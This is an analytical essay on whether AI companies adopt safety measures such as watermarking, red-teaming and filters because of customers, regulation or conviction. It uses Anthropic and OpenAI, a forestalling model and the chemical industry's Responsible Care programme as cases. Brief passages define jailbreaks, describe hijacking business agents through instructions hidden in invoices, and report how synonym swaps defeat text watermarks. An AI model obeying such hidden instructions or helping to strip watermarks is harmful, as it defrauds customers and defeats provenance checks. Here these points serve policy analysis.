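# Regulation and political pressure as reasons AI companies adopt safety measures

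## Safety measures that customers pay for and safety measures that governments ask for

AI companies try to keep their models from causing harm by testing them before release, having them refuse some requests, guarding the files that make up the models, and publishing reports on what could go wrong. Companies would take some of these measures without government pressure because customers want them. They take others because a government asked for them, wrote them into law, or seemed about to. The two kinds can look identical from outside the company, and people disagree about how much of this work is due to politics.

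A safety measure is anything a developer does to lower the risk of harm from its models, such as testing them, limiting access, securing them, publishing risk policies or delaying a release. The developers discussed here make frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry.

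Definitions of frontier AI differ. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), which sixteen organisations signed in May 2024, define it as models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Under the first definition, a model stops being frontier AI once better models overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check in advance, so they have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the thresholds as 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive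 order. It adds that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk.

### What a frontier developer sells

Frontier developers sell the use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually easy example to describe because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, customers mostly pay for usage, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

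Individuals use Claude through a chat service for adults. Companies buy an enterprise version or build the model into their own software through an API (a programming interface), which they can get directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Governments buy AI services too, so a security clause in a public contract is both a customer's demand and a government's demand. But for a company with Anthropic's sources of revenue, "what customers want" largely means what big businesses want.

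### The main kinds of safety measure

Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, which publishes a self-reported list of its safety measures on a page called the Transparency Hub.

- Testing by the developer. Besides measuring what a model can do, developers carry out red-teaming: they test the model by deliberately trying to make it do harm. Anthropic took advice from specialists at Thorn, a child-safety organisation, on the signals of grooming, and worked those signals into its filters and later tests.
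- Testing by outsiders. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or checks its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has done this for Anthropic.
- Filters. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that monitor what goes into a model and what comes out, and block harmful material.
- Limits on access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can search software for security holes, to selected partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems.
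- Staged release. Employees try a new model first, then a few customers, then everyone.
- Security. Anthropic puts its models behind two-party controls, so that one person alone cannot get at them.
- Rewards for finding flaws. Under a "bug bounty" the company pays outsiders who report a way around its filters.
- Publication. A system card is the document published with a model that reports its capabilities, tests and known risks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023.
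- Delay. Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* recounts.

### What can drive a measure

Customer demand is the simplest reason for AI companies to adopt safety measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and making models that appeal to large firms, because "businesses value trust and reliability." He has an interest in believing this, but some of what Anthropic offers fits the remark well: audit logs, controls on what each employee may do, and security attestations that a buyer's own staff can inspect.

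The mildest form of political pressure is the voluntary commitment, a company's public promise to a government with no legal penalty written into it. The clearest form is law. For example, in December 2025 Anthropic published a second safety framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, and with other legal requirements.

A company that expects a law may prepare for it or try to head it off before anyone votes on it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring forecast a push for legislation on frontier-model safety but thought the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because different parties would hold Congress and the White House. Governments can also put pressure on companies through investigations, which can force a company to hand over documents, take up executives'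 time and damage its reputation without any new rule. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a running list of lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies, including AI developers.

Legal liability is the prospect of paying for harm after a lawsuit. Politicians can widen it, but injured people and courts enforce it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to place a duty of care on AI firms. In law generally, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and people harmed by a breach can often sue.

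The company's own convictions are the last driver and the hardest to observe. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares in the United States, describe Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. Because the filing is meant to help sell shares, its statements of purpose are weak evidence of what the company believes. The legal form is somewhat better evidence because it gives directors room to turn down profit, though it doesn't require them to do so in any particular case. The company's decisions therefore depend a good deal on the beliefs of its seven co-founders, who will hold 50.1% of the votes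 on most stockholder matters through a company of their own.

A single measure can have all of these drivers at once. One example is resistance to misuse, meaning how hard it is to get a model to help with an attack. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model past its limits. Customers have a reason to want this, since a shop that puts Claude on its website does not want visitors jailbreaking it. There is also a political reason. The Seoul signatories promised two governments that they would red-team their models for severe and novel threats, and Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A victim might also sue. Finally, Anthropic says it cares about these risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company warned in its prospectus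 that people could use AI to design biological weapons, and described guardrails meant to stop them.

Customers and governments don't always care about the same kinds of misuse. A shop that uses an AI model worries about abusive replies and leaked data. It gains almost nothing from a filter against questions about pathogens, and a biotechnology firm may dislike that filter if it blocks legitimate research. So customer demand could explain a fair amount of misuse resistance without explaining the safeguards against mass casualties. Estimating how much each source of pressure contributes requires evidence about timing, wording and comparable companies, which the next section sets out.

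### Why the driver matters

A safety measure tends to last as long as the reason for it. Of Anthropic's two safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and the company revised it on its own authority in February 2026. It cannot drop the other, its compliance framework, as freely while SB 53 is in force. But SB 53 lasts only as long as legislators let it. Congress could set it aside through federal preemption, in which a US federal law or order overrides state laws, and Anthropic would then keep the compliance framework only if it had another reason to. Audit logs would survive that change because customers would still want them. But a customer-driven measure is at risk if buyers come to prefer a competitor's product that is cheaper or refuses less.

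The reason a company adopts a safety measure also affects whom the measure protects. A hospital that buys an AI service will pay to keep its patients' records confidential, but nobody in that sale pays to protect strangers who might die in an attack planned with the same model. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality, and such costs are central to Schuett and colleagues' case for regulation. They expect that market incentives alone would lead developers to invest too little in safety. They also point out that the damage could exceed what a developer is able to pay, which weakens liability as a reason to adopt safety measures.

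Anderljung and colleagues likewise judged self-regulation unlikely to be enough. The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who wrote without their employers' endorsement. Readers can see this as insiders admitting their industry's limits, or as an early example of companies using safety talk to get rules that suit them, as critics allege they do.

Despite the externality argument, developers have some commercial reason to protect third parties, because a developer whose model helped to kill people would probably lose customers. The strength of that incentive is hard to judge, since it depends on whether anyone could trace the attack to the model. Political pressure doesn't automatically protect third parties either. In 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, by Crowell & Moring's count. Those votes show that AI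 had become a political issue, but limits on where companies may build do not make models harder to misuse.

Companies may do safety work visibly rather than thoroughly, because people reward what they can see. The Seoul signatories agreed to demonstrate their good conduct by publishing a safety framework, and an official can easily confirm that a company published one on time. But few officials have the expertise and access to judge whether the danger thresholds in it make sense. Detailed legal rules do not fully solve this problem, because although specific rules are easier to enforce, Schuett and colleagues note that they can encourage a box-ticking attitude.

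Customers also check for formal compliance. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a purchasing department can ask for the certificate without learning how the model behaves under attack. Liability is a little different, because a court can demand internal records after something goes wrong. That gives a company some reason to do careful work that nobody sees at the time, and sincere concern about safety could do the same.

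### Political events from July 2023 to December 2026

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the dates of most of the federal events since July 2025, and its *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives the date of the Utah letter.

- 21 July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- 30 October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI
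- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit
- May 2024: final passage of the EU AI Act
- 7 February 2025: latest additions to the list of Seoul signatories, as recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)
- 1 July 2025: US Senate vote on a moratorium on state AI laws
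- 2 August 2025: start of the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models
- 29 September 2025: signing of California's SB 53
- 11 December 2025: President Trump's executive order on state AI laws
- 12 February 2026: White House letter on Utah's AI bill, HB 286
- 20 March 2026: White House legislative framework for AI
- 23 July 2026: introduction of the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives
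- 14 September 2026: press report of a draft AI bill in the US Senate
- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- 3 November 2026: US midterm elections
- 19 November 2026: release of an outline for a revised FRONTIER Act
- 1 December 2026: Washington panel on federal preemption, covered by Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*

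## How to tell which pressure produced a measure

A company that promises a government it will red-team its models may already have been doing so, or may have planned to start anyway. In that case the promise is sincere and the testing is real, but the government has achieved little. The part of a measure that would not have existed without the pressure is called its additionality. Working out how much safety work political pressure causes requires an estimate of additionality, because nobody can directly observe what the same company would have done without the pressure.

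It is hard to tell whether a voluntary commitment changed what a company did. When the White House announced its voluntary commitments in July 2023, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies would already be red-teaming their models before release, and that several already published some information about their models while withholding the rest. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later suggested that companies could publish a report about six months after making a commitment, which would help to show whether they had changed what they would otherwise have done. The White House set up no such reporting in 2023, so outsiders have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

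Additionality also comes in degrees. Pressure might bring a measure forward by a year, extend it from one model to all of them, or stop a company from quietly dropping it. The same measure can be additional at one company and not at its competitor.

Six kinds of evidence help estimate which pressure produced a measure: timing, wording, geography, persistence, comparison with companies that did not sign, and lost sales. Any of them can mislead. Marking AI-generated content is a good test case because OpenAI reportedly had a working way to mark text years before it released one, and the companies have been unusually open about why they eventually acted.

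### How marking works and what the law requires

Companies mark AI-generated content mainly by attaching a signed note to the file or by putting a watermark in the content itself. The note records which system made the file, usually in a format called C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it, and is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Google's SynthID, a watermark, makes tiny changes to a picture's pixels that can survive cropping and screenshots, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026).

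A text watermark works through the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, often choosing at random among several acceptable candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit it. The check needs a fairly long passage and works poorly where only one continuation is right, as in arithmetic and much computer code.

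Editing makes the watermark harder to detect. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its own system, textGrain. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) and about 95% of 400-token passages. When the testers replaced a tenth of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms, detection fell from about 92% to 62%, and when they replaced a quarter, it fell to 17%.

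Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The rule applies to companies outside the EU if people use the output inside it, and fines can go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026). When lawmakers amended the Act, they gave systems already on the market an extension until 2 December, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which is separate from the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

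California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it requires generative AI services with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in their output and offer users a visible one. They must also provide a free detection tool, which the California Legislature limited to images, video and audio. The main difference from the EU is therefore that California's law does not cover text.

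The big developers now mark much of their AI-generated content. Anthropic watermarks text from all its new models and attaches C2PA metadata to image files. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks to images, and on 5 October it announced text watermarks for the EU. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in August that Google already watermarked most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Meta uses C2PA and an image watermark in its consumer products, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

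### Timing

A measure that appears just before a deadline or a hearing was probably adopted partly because of it. Text watermarks at Anthropic and OpenAI fit this pattern closely. Anthropic started with models launched on or after 2 August, the day the duty began. By November, according to its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it had also added watermarks to several older models, shortly before their December deadline. OpenAI announced its watermarks eight weeks before that deadline.

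OpenAI's earlier actions make its timing more telling. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year, according to The Decoder (2024). OpenAI's blog confirmed that a method existed. In an update quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the company said it would "continue to consider" the method while it looked into alternatives. So OpenAI had a usable method, or something close to one, for about three years and released a text watermark only when a legal deadline was near.

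The dates fit much less well for images. According to OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began attaching C2PA notes to DALL-E 3 images in 2024. That was two years before Article 50 applied, but it doesn't rule out political pressure. OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would mark audio and visual content, and by mid-2024 the EU duty was clearly coming. At Google, the law can have done little for text watermarking except make it harder to stop.

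Dates also mislead because lawmakers often choose them with the industry in mind. The extra four months for existing systems gave companies time to adapt older products. California moved its start date from January to August 2026 in a bill the governor signed in October 2025 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). The National Law Review explains the move as a way to match the EU's timetable. A company that improved its image marks that August could have been responding to either law or both. Improvements to text marks are easier to attribute because only the EU law covers text.

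### Wording

A company that describes a measure in the government's words probably wrote the description with the government's document open. Anthropic's help page uses the term "machine-readable" for its marks, as Article 50 does, and cites the article down to the paragraph. Anthropic offers the watermark detector to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, and attributes that list to its commitments under the Transparency Code. Shared wording is weaker evidence of why the company adopted the measure, because a company can easily rewrite an old policy in new legal language.

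Regulators can also borrow from companies. The European Commission drew the Transparency Code's drafting group partly from providers of generative AI systems, and OpenAI has said that it contributed. Some of the Code's technical detail came out of talks with providers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), one of the academics who chaired the drafting said that they had discussed the minimum length of text with the major providers before setting it at 200 tokens. If a company's practice later matches the Code on that point, the company may have obeyed the Commission, or the Commission may have accepted what companies could already do.

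An explicit statement of motive is stronger evidence than matching vocabulary. Anthropic wrote that it was adding the watermark "to comply with the EU AI Act", and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) also presents text watermarking as a response to the Act. But each company has an interest in how people assign credit and blame. Text watermarks are unpopular with some users, so it helps a company to attribute them to the EU. Image marks are less controversial, and OpenAI presents those as the product of its own years of research. Such statements deserve the most weight when they agree with something burdensome or awkward that the company did.

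### Where the company offers the measure

A company that believes in a measure, or whose customers everywhere want it, has little reason to limit it to one region. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that OpenAI turns on text watermarks by default only for ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool) in the European Union. Developers elsewhere can turn them on for some models. This is a very clear sign of legal pressure, because the product is the same inside and outside the EU and the main difference is the law.

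Anthropic, by contrast, applies its watermark worldwide. The company said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region and would keep evaluating other approaches, so it may narrow the coverage later. A measure can spread far beyond the law that caused it because one version is easier to run than two, so worldwide coverage alone is not enough to show that conviction or global demand produced the measure.

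A measure that appears only in Europe might be there because European customers ask for it, but the law can create that demand. For example, Anthropic lets businesses use its watermark detector if they have to check their own Claude output under the AI Act. Customer pressure and government pressure can therefore overlap, and a sales record that shows buyers asking for a feature does not prove that politics had no part in it.

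### Persistence after the pressure ends

If a company drops a measure soon after a government loses interest, it was probably keeping the measure because of the pressure, whereas if the measure stays, the company presumably has some other reason for it. The 2023 commitments should offer a test, because the government that obtained them left office and its executive order on AI was withdrawn. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments themselves. OpenAI also went further with images after the change of government, adding SynthID watermarks and a page where anyone can check whether a picture came from its models.

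This is weak evidence that OpenAI had its own reasons for marking images, because the EU had passed its AI Act before the earlier pressure faded. A company that expected to have to mark images in Europe from 2026 had good reason to keep its system in 2025. The test works well only when no new pressure replaces the old one, which is uncommon in AI policy.

Text watermarks haven't undergone this test, because Article 50 is still in force. Even if the EU repealed it and a company kept its watermark, the reason would be hard to determine. Anthropic says its watermark has a negligible effect on speed and no effect on the price of running the model. A company might keep something that cheap out of inertia, or because removing it would attract bad publicity. Keeping a measure is more informative when it costs a lot every year, as large testing teams do.

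### Signatories and comparable companies

The best way to measure a pledge's effect is, in principle, to compare companies that signed it with similar ones that didn't. This is difficult because companies choose whether to sign, and those that find a promise easy to keep are the most likely to make it. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments tended to score higher on keeping them. Signing may change behaviour, or the more careful companies may have signed first. The study scored only signatories, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

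The Transparency Code has the same problem. The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 had 266 signatories. The providers it names include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI, Midjourney and Amazon do not appear in its table of providers. Those three are still under regulatory pressure, because Article 50 binds them whether they sign or not. According to the Commission's instructions for signatories, companies that sign have less paperwork, and enforcement concentrates on whether they follow the Code. Comparing the two groups could therefore show at most what the Code adds to the law, not what the law itself achieves.

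A comparison inside one company avoids some of these problems. In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would develop marking for audio and visual content, but not for text. Over the next year or so it began marking images and held back its text watermark. The same managers faced the same politicians in both cases, so the difference suggests that the pledge mattered. This is better than most evidence about voluntary commitments, but images and text differ in other ways. An open standard for labelling image files was available, whereas OpenAI worried that people could easily defeat a text watermark. The pledge may also have left out text because companies were unwilling to promise it.

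### Lost sales that no customer asked for

A company that gives up business to adopt a safety measure must have some reason other than pleasing its customers. OpenAI's text watermark is an unusual case because the company had measured the likely loss. In a survey of ChatGPT users, almost 30% said they would use the service less if it had watermarks, according to Search Engine Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal. A separate worldwide survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Willison (2024). Both results are plausible, because a teacher would want to know which essays came from ChatGPT, while a student who pays for it would want to hide that. Most of the people who benefit from watermarks aren't the ones paying for ChatGPT, so customer demand was unlikely to produce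 the measure.

OpenAI also had a technical reason to hold back, since anyone could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered. But when OpenAI went ahead in the EU in October 2026, the law had changed and the technical problem remained, as the textGrain results show.

Anthropic also accepted some annoyance over the watermark. Users cannot switch it off, and critics complained that it must make Claude's writing worse. Anthropic denies this, and the academics who chaired the drafting of the Code say that quality suffers only in very short texts. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took it as a sign of compliance that Anthropic first disclosed the watermark in an update to its help pages rather than as a product launch. That seems right, because companies usually promote features that sell, although Anthropic did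 publish a long public explanation in mid-August.

Lost sales are easy to misread. Survey answers are a poor guide to whether people will cancel a subscription. The loss also depends on what rivals do. A ChatGPT user who disliked watermarks in 2023 could switch to a service without them. That is now much harder in the EU, where the law covers every provider, so OpenAI may lose very few sales today by adopting a measure that would have lost it many earlier. Lost sales also show only that the company wasn't following its customers, which conviction or fear of lawsuits could explain too. OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only in Europe, which makes conviction an unlikely explanation.

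### Measures that buyers have reason to want

These tests are easier to use with a comparison group of measures that companies would probably take even if no government cared about AI. Plausible examples are security certification, controls on how long the provider keeps a customer's data, defences against the hijacking of business agents, and uptime (the share of time that a service is working). A business agent is an AI model that carries out tasks for a business, such as reading and paying invoices, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Uptime is more about reliability than safety, but it is included as the clearest example of something businesses will pay for.

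When any of the four fails, the buyer bears the loss. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes an agent send money to a thief, the customer loses the money. If the service goes down, the customer's staff sit idle. Buyers can see these problems without the government pointing them out. Such measures can be expected to appear at the same time as the product that needs them, to be available in every country where the company sells, and to feature in its advertising. Text watermarking at OpenAI and Anthropic looks different in almost every respect.

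The case for customer demand still rests partly on an inference from who bears the loss. Contracts and surveys of buyers would be the best evidence. A seller's opinion of what its customers value, such as Amodei's remark about trust and reliability, is much weaker evidence. Some customer demand also comes from the law. A hospital may insist that its data be deleted because privacy law binds the hospital. A certificate can impress buyers and officials equally, so it is weak evidence on its own of which group the company had in mind.

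The table applies this reasoning to nine measures. The grades in the last column are judgements about how well the evidence supports the likely driver of each measure. They do not measure how much good it does.

| Measure | Likely main driver | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermarks at OpenAI and Anthropic | EU law | Strong: both companies cite the law, the dates match, and OpenAI limits the default to the EU |
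| Marks on images | Industry standards and the company's own choice, with the 2023 pledge and then the law adding pressure | Moderate that marking began before the legal duty; weak on how much the pledge added |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | California's SB 53 and other laws | Strong: Anthropic says that it wrote the framework to comply |
| Red-teaming before release | The company's own practice and customers, with pledges later widening it | Moderate that it came before the pledges; weak on how far they widened it |
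| Filters on questions about pathogens | Conviction, fear of liability and politics | Moderate that ordinary customers are not the main reason; weak on which of the others matters most |
| Security certification | Customers, including governments as buyers | Moderate: purchasing departments can use it directly, but it also impresses officials |
| Data-retention controls | Customers, some of whom have legal duties of their own | Moderate: the customer bears much of the loss from a leak |
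| Defences against hijacked business agents | Customers | Moderate: the customer bears the direct loss, though attacks can also hurt outsiders |
| Uptime | Customers | Fairly strong, though by inference: an outage hurts the buyer at once, and few others have reason to press for it |

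## Why companies act before a law is passed

OpenAI held back its text watermark until the EU required one. But companies also adopt safety measures that no law yet requires, and one reason is to forestall regulation, which means acting voluntarily to make a binding rule less likely or milder. Forestalling depends on the regulatory threat, which is how likely a company thinks a costly rule is if it does nothing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on industries to regulate themselves. An industry that shows legislators it can police its own members gives them less reason to regulate it.

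### How a modest step can stop a stricter rule

The economic theory of forestalling comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), a paper about pollution. In its model, the threat comes from consumers, who would gain from a strict rule but must organise, raise money and lobby to get one. Companies know this and can act first, voluntarily restraining themselves enough that a campaign is no longer worth the money and effort.

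For example, suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign to pass it would cost 30. If the companies do nothing, the public gains a net 70 by campaigning. If the companies volunteer measures worth 75, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The companies avoid the last quarter of what the law would have demanded, and the last part of a clean-up is often the most expensive.

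The public also does slightly better, since it gets 75 without a campaign instead of 70 with one, so forestalling is not necessarily a trick. But the public has to know what the voluntary measures are worth. If people believe the measures are worth 75 when they are really worth 40, they will call off a campaign they should have fought. This is a serious problem in AI because few outsiders can judge how well a safeguard works.

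Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether companies cut toxic chemical releases to forestall regulation. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases when membership grew. This supports the theory, but conservation groups can also organise boycotts and bring lawsuits, so membership probably measures more than the chance of a new law.

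### A worked example

A simplified model shows how much voluntary effort to expect from one company. The company chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 (nothing) and 1 (everything a strict law would require). It wants to make the following sum as small as possible:

c(s) + p(s)L

Here c(s) is the cost of effort s, p(s) is the chance that a law passes given that effort, and L is what the law would cost the company. Suppose c(s) = 40s², so each extra bit of effort costs more than the one before. Suppose also that L = 100 and p(s) = 0.6 − 0.5s, so a company that makes no effort faces a 60% chance of a law.

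If the company makes no safety effort, its expected cost is 60. At any effort level s, a little more effort costs 80s per unit and saves 50 per unit by making the law less likely. The company's best choice is s = 0.625, where the two are equal. It then spends about 16 on safety and faces a 29% chance of a law, for a total expected cost of about 44.

If the political mood changes so that p = 0.1(1 − s), extra effort saves only 10 per unit, and the best level falls to 0.125. The company then does a fifth as much as before, even though its technology, its managers and the risk to the public haven't changed. The model's main prediction is therefore that voluntary effort falls when the threat falls.

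The table adds a case where a law is very likely whatever the company does, and a case where two companies face the strong threat together and each has half the influence over it.

| Situation | Chance of a law | Best effort | Expected cost (with no effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong threat | 0.6 − 0.5s | 0.625 | 44 (60) |
| Weak threat | 0.1(1 − s) | 0.125 | 9 (10) |
| Law very likely regardless | 0.9 | 0 | 90 (90) |
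| Strong threat shared by two companies | 0.6 − 0.25 × (sum of both efforts) | 0.3125 each | 48 each (60) |

The case of the very likely law shows that a company's effort to forestall a law depends on how much it thinks it can change the outcome, as well as on the size of the threat. A company that considers a law inevitable has no reason to try to forestall it, but may still start early to make compliance cheaper. If each unit of effort cut the eventual cost of the law by 50, the best effort in that row would rise from 0 to about 0.56. An outsider who saw only the effort could easily mistake this preparation for an attempt to prevent the law.

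In the shared case, each company makes half the effort that one company would make alone, because it pays for all of its own effort while its rival gets half the benefit. If both chose an effort level of 0.625, each company's cost would fall to 44. But if one did so, the other could lower its own cost to about 40 by returning to 0.3125. Because of this free-riding, an industry has a reason to write a joint code, but each member is also tempted to break it.

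The model also leaves out liability. Suppose the company expects lawsuits to cost it 30 if it does nothing, and proportionally less as its effort rises. Its optimal effort under the weak threat is then 0.5 instead of 0.125. The risk of lawsuits can therefore lead a company to keep a measure after politicians lose interest, even if the company doesn't care much about safety.

This account also omits conviction as a motive. Lenox allows that altruistic self-regulation may last in closely held private companies, whose owners can choose to accept lower returns. Anthropic's founders might be in a similar position, because they will keep a majority of the votes. Companies may also support a rule because it burdens their competitors more than it burdens them, in which case L could be negative.

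A voluntary agreement does not prove that companies faced a threat of legislation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may turn to such agreements because political opposition has made anything stronger impossible. In the model's terms, p is already low, and the company gives up little by signing. An official who announces company promises may have secured them by skilfully threatening a law, or may have settled for them because no law could pass.

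### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on joint codes. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

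*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Each company set its own goals, assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the industry association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

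King and Lenox could measure the results because US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987. They used ten years of reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

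Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models, members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The data therefore give fairly good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but much weaker reason to think it did harm.

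Over the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Reductions sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outsiders' attention to these non-members. If so, a company could escape some of the pressure by joining, which would help explain why the dirtier companies joined.

None of this contradicts Maxwell and colleagues. Companies may well have cut emissions because they feared regulation, even if joining the programme added nothing. The lesson for AI is to judge a commitment by its effect on what companies do, because more companies can sign it without changing their behaviour.

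The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Responsible Care also covered accidents, transport and relations with neighbours, so it might have had benefits that emissions data don't measure.

Later research has also been unfavourable to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants had higher emissions than other plants throughout the period they studied, and said that this confirmed Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result for the early years.

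### Outside checks and penalties

King and Lenox thought Responsible Care needed penalties imposed by informed outsiders. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators run to police their own safety. The Institute is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry was also small and faced less competition, which may partly explain the Institute's success.

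Similarly, King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective voluntary programmes rely on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. Outside checks may not be enough without that pressure. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but Vidovic and colleagues found no statistically clear change afterwards in how fast members' emissions fell relative to other plants'.

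*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to do so if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

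They also found that facilities kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which the simple forestalling model does not predict. This may be partly because a company that signs under direct threat wants the threat to go away, and signing may be enough for that. The worked example treats effort as a single number, but a company decides both whether to promise and how hard to work afterwards. A threat may get companies to sign but do little to make them follow through unless somebody keeps monitoring them.

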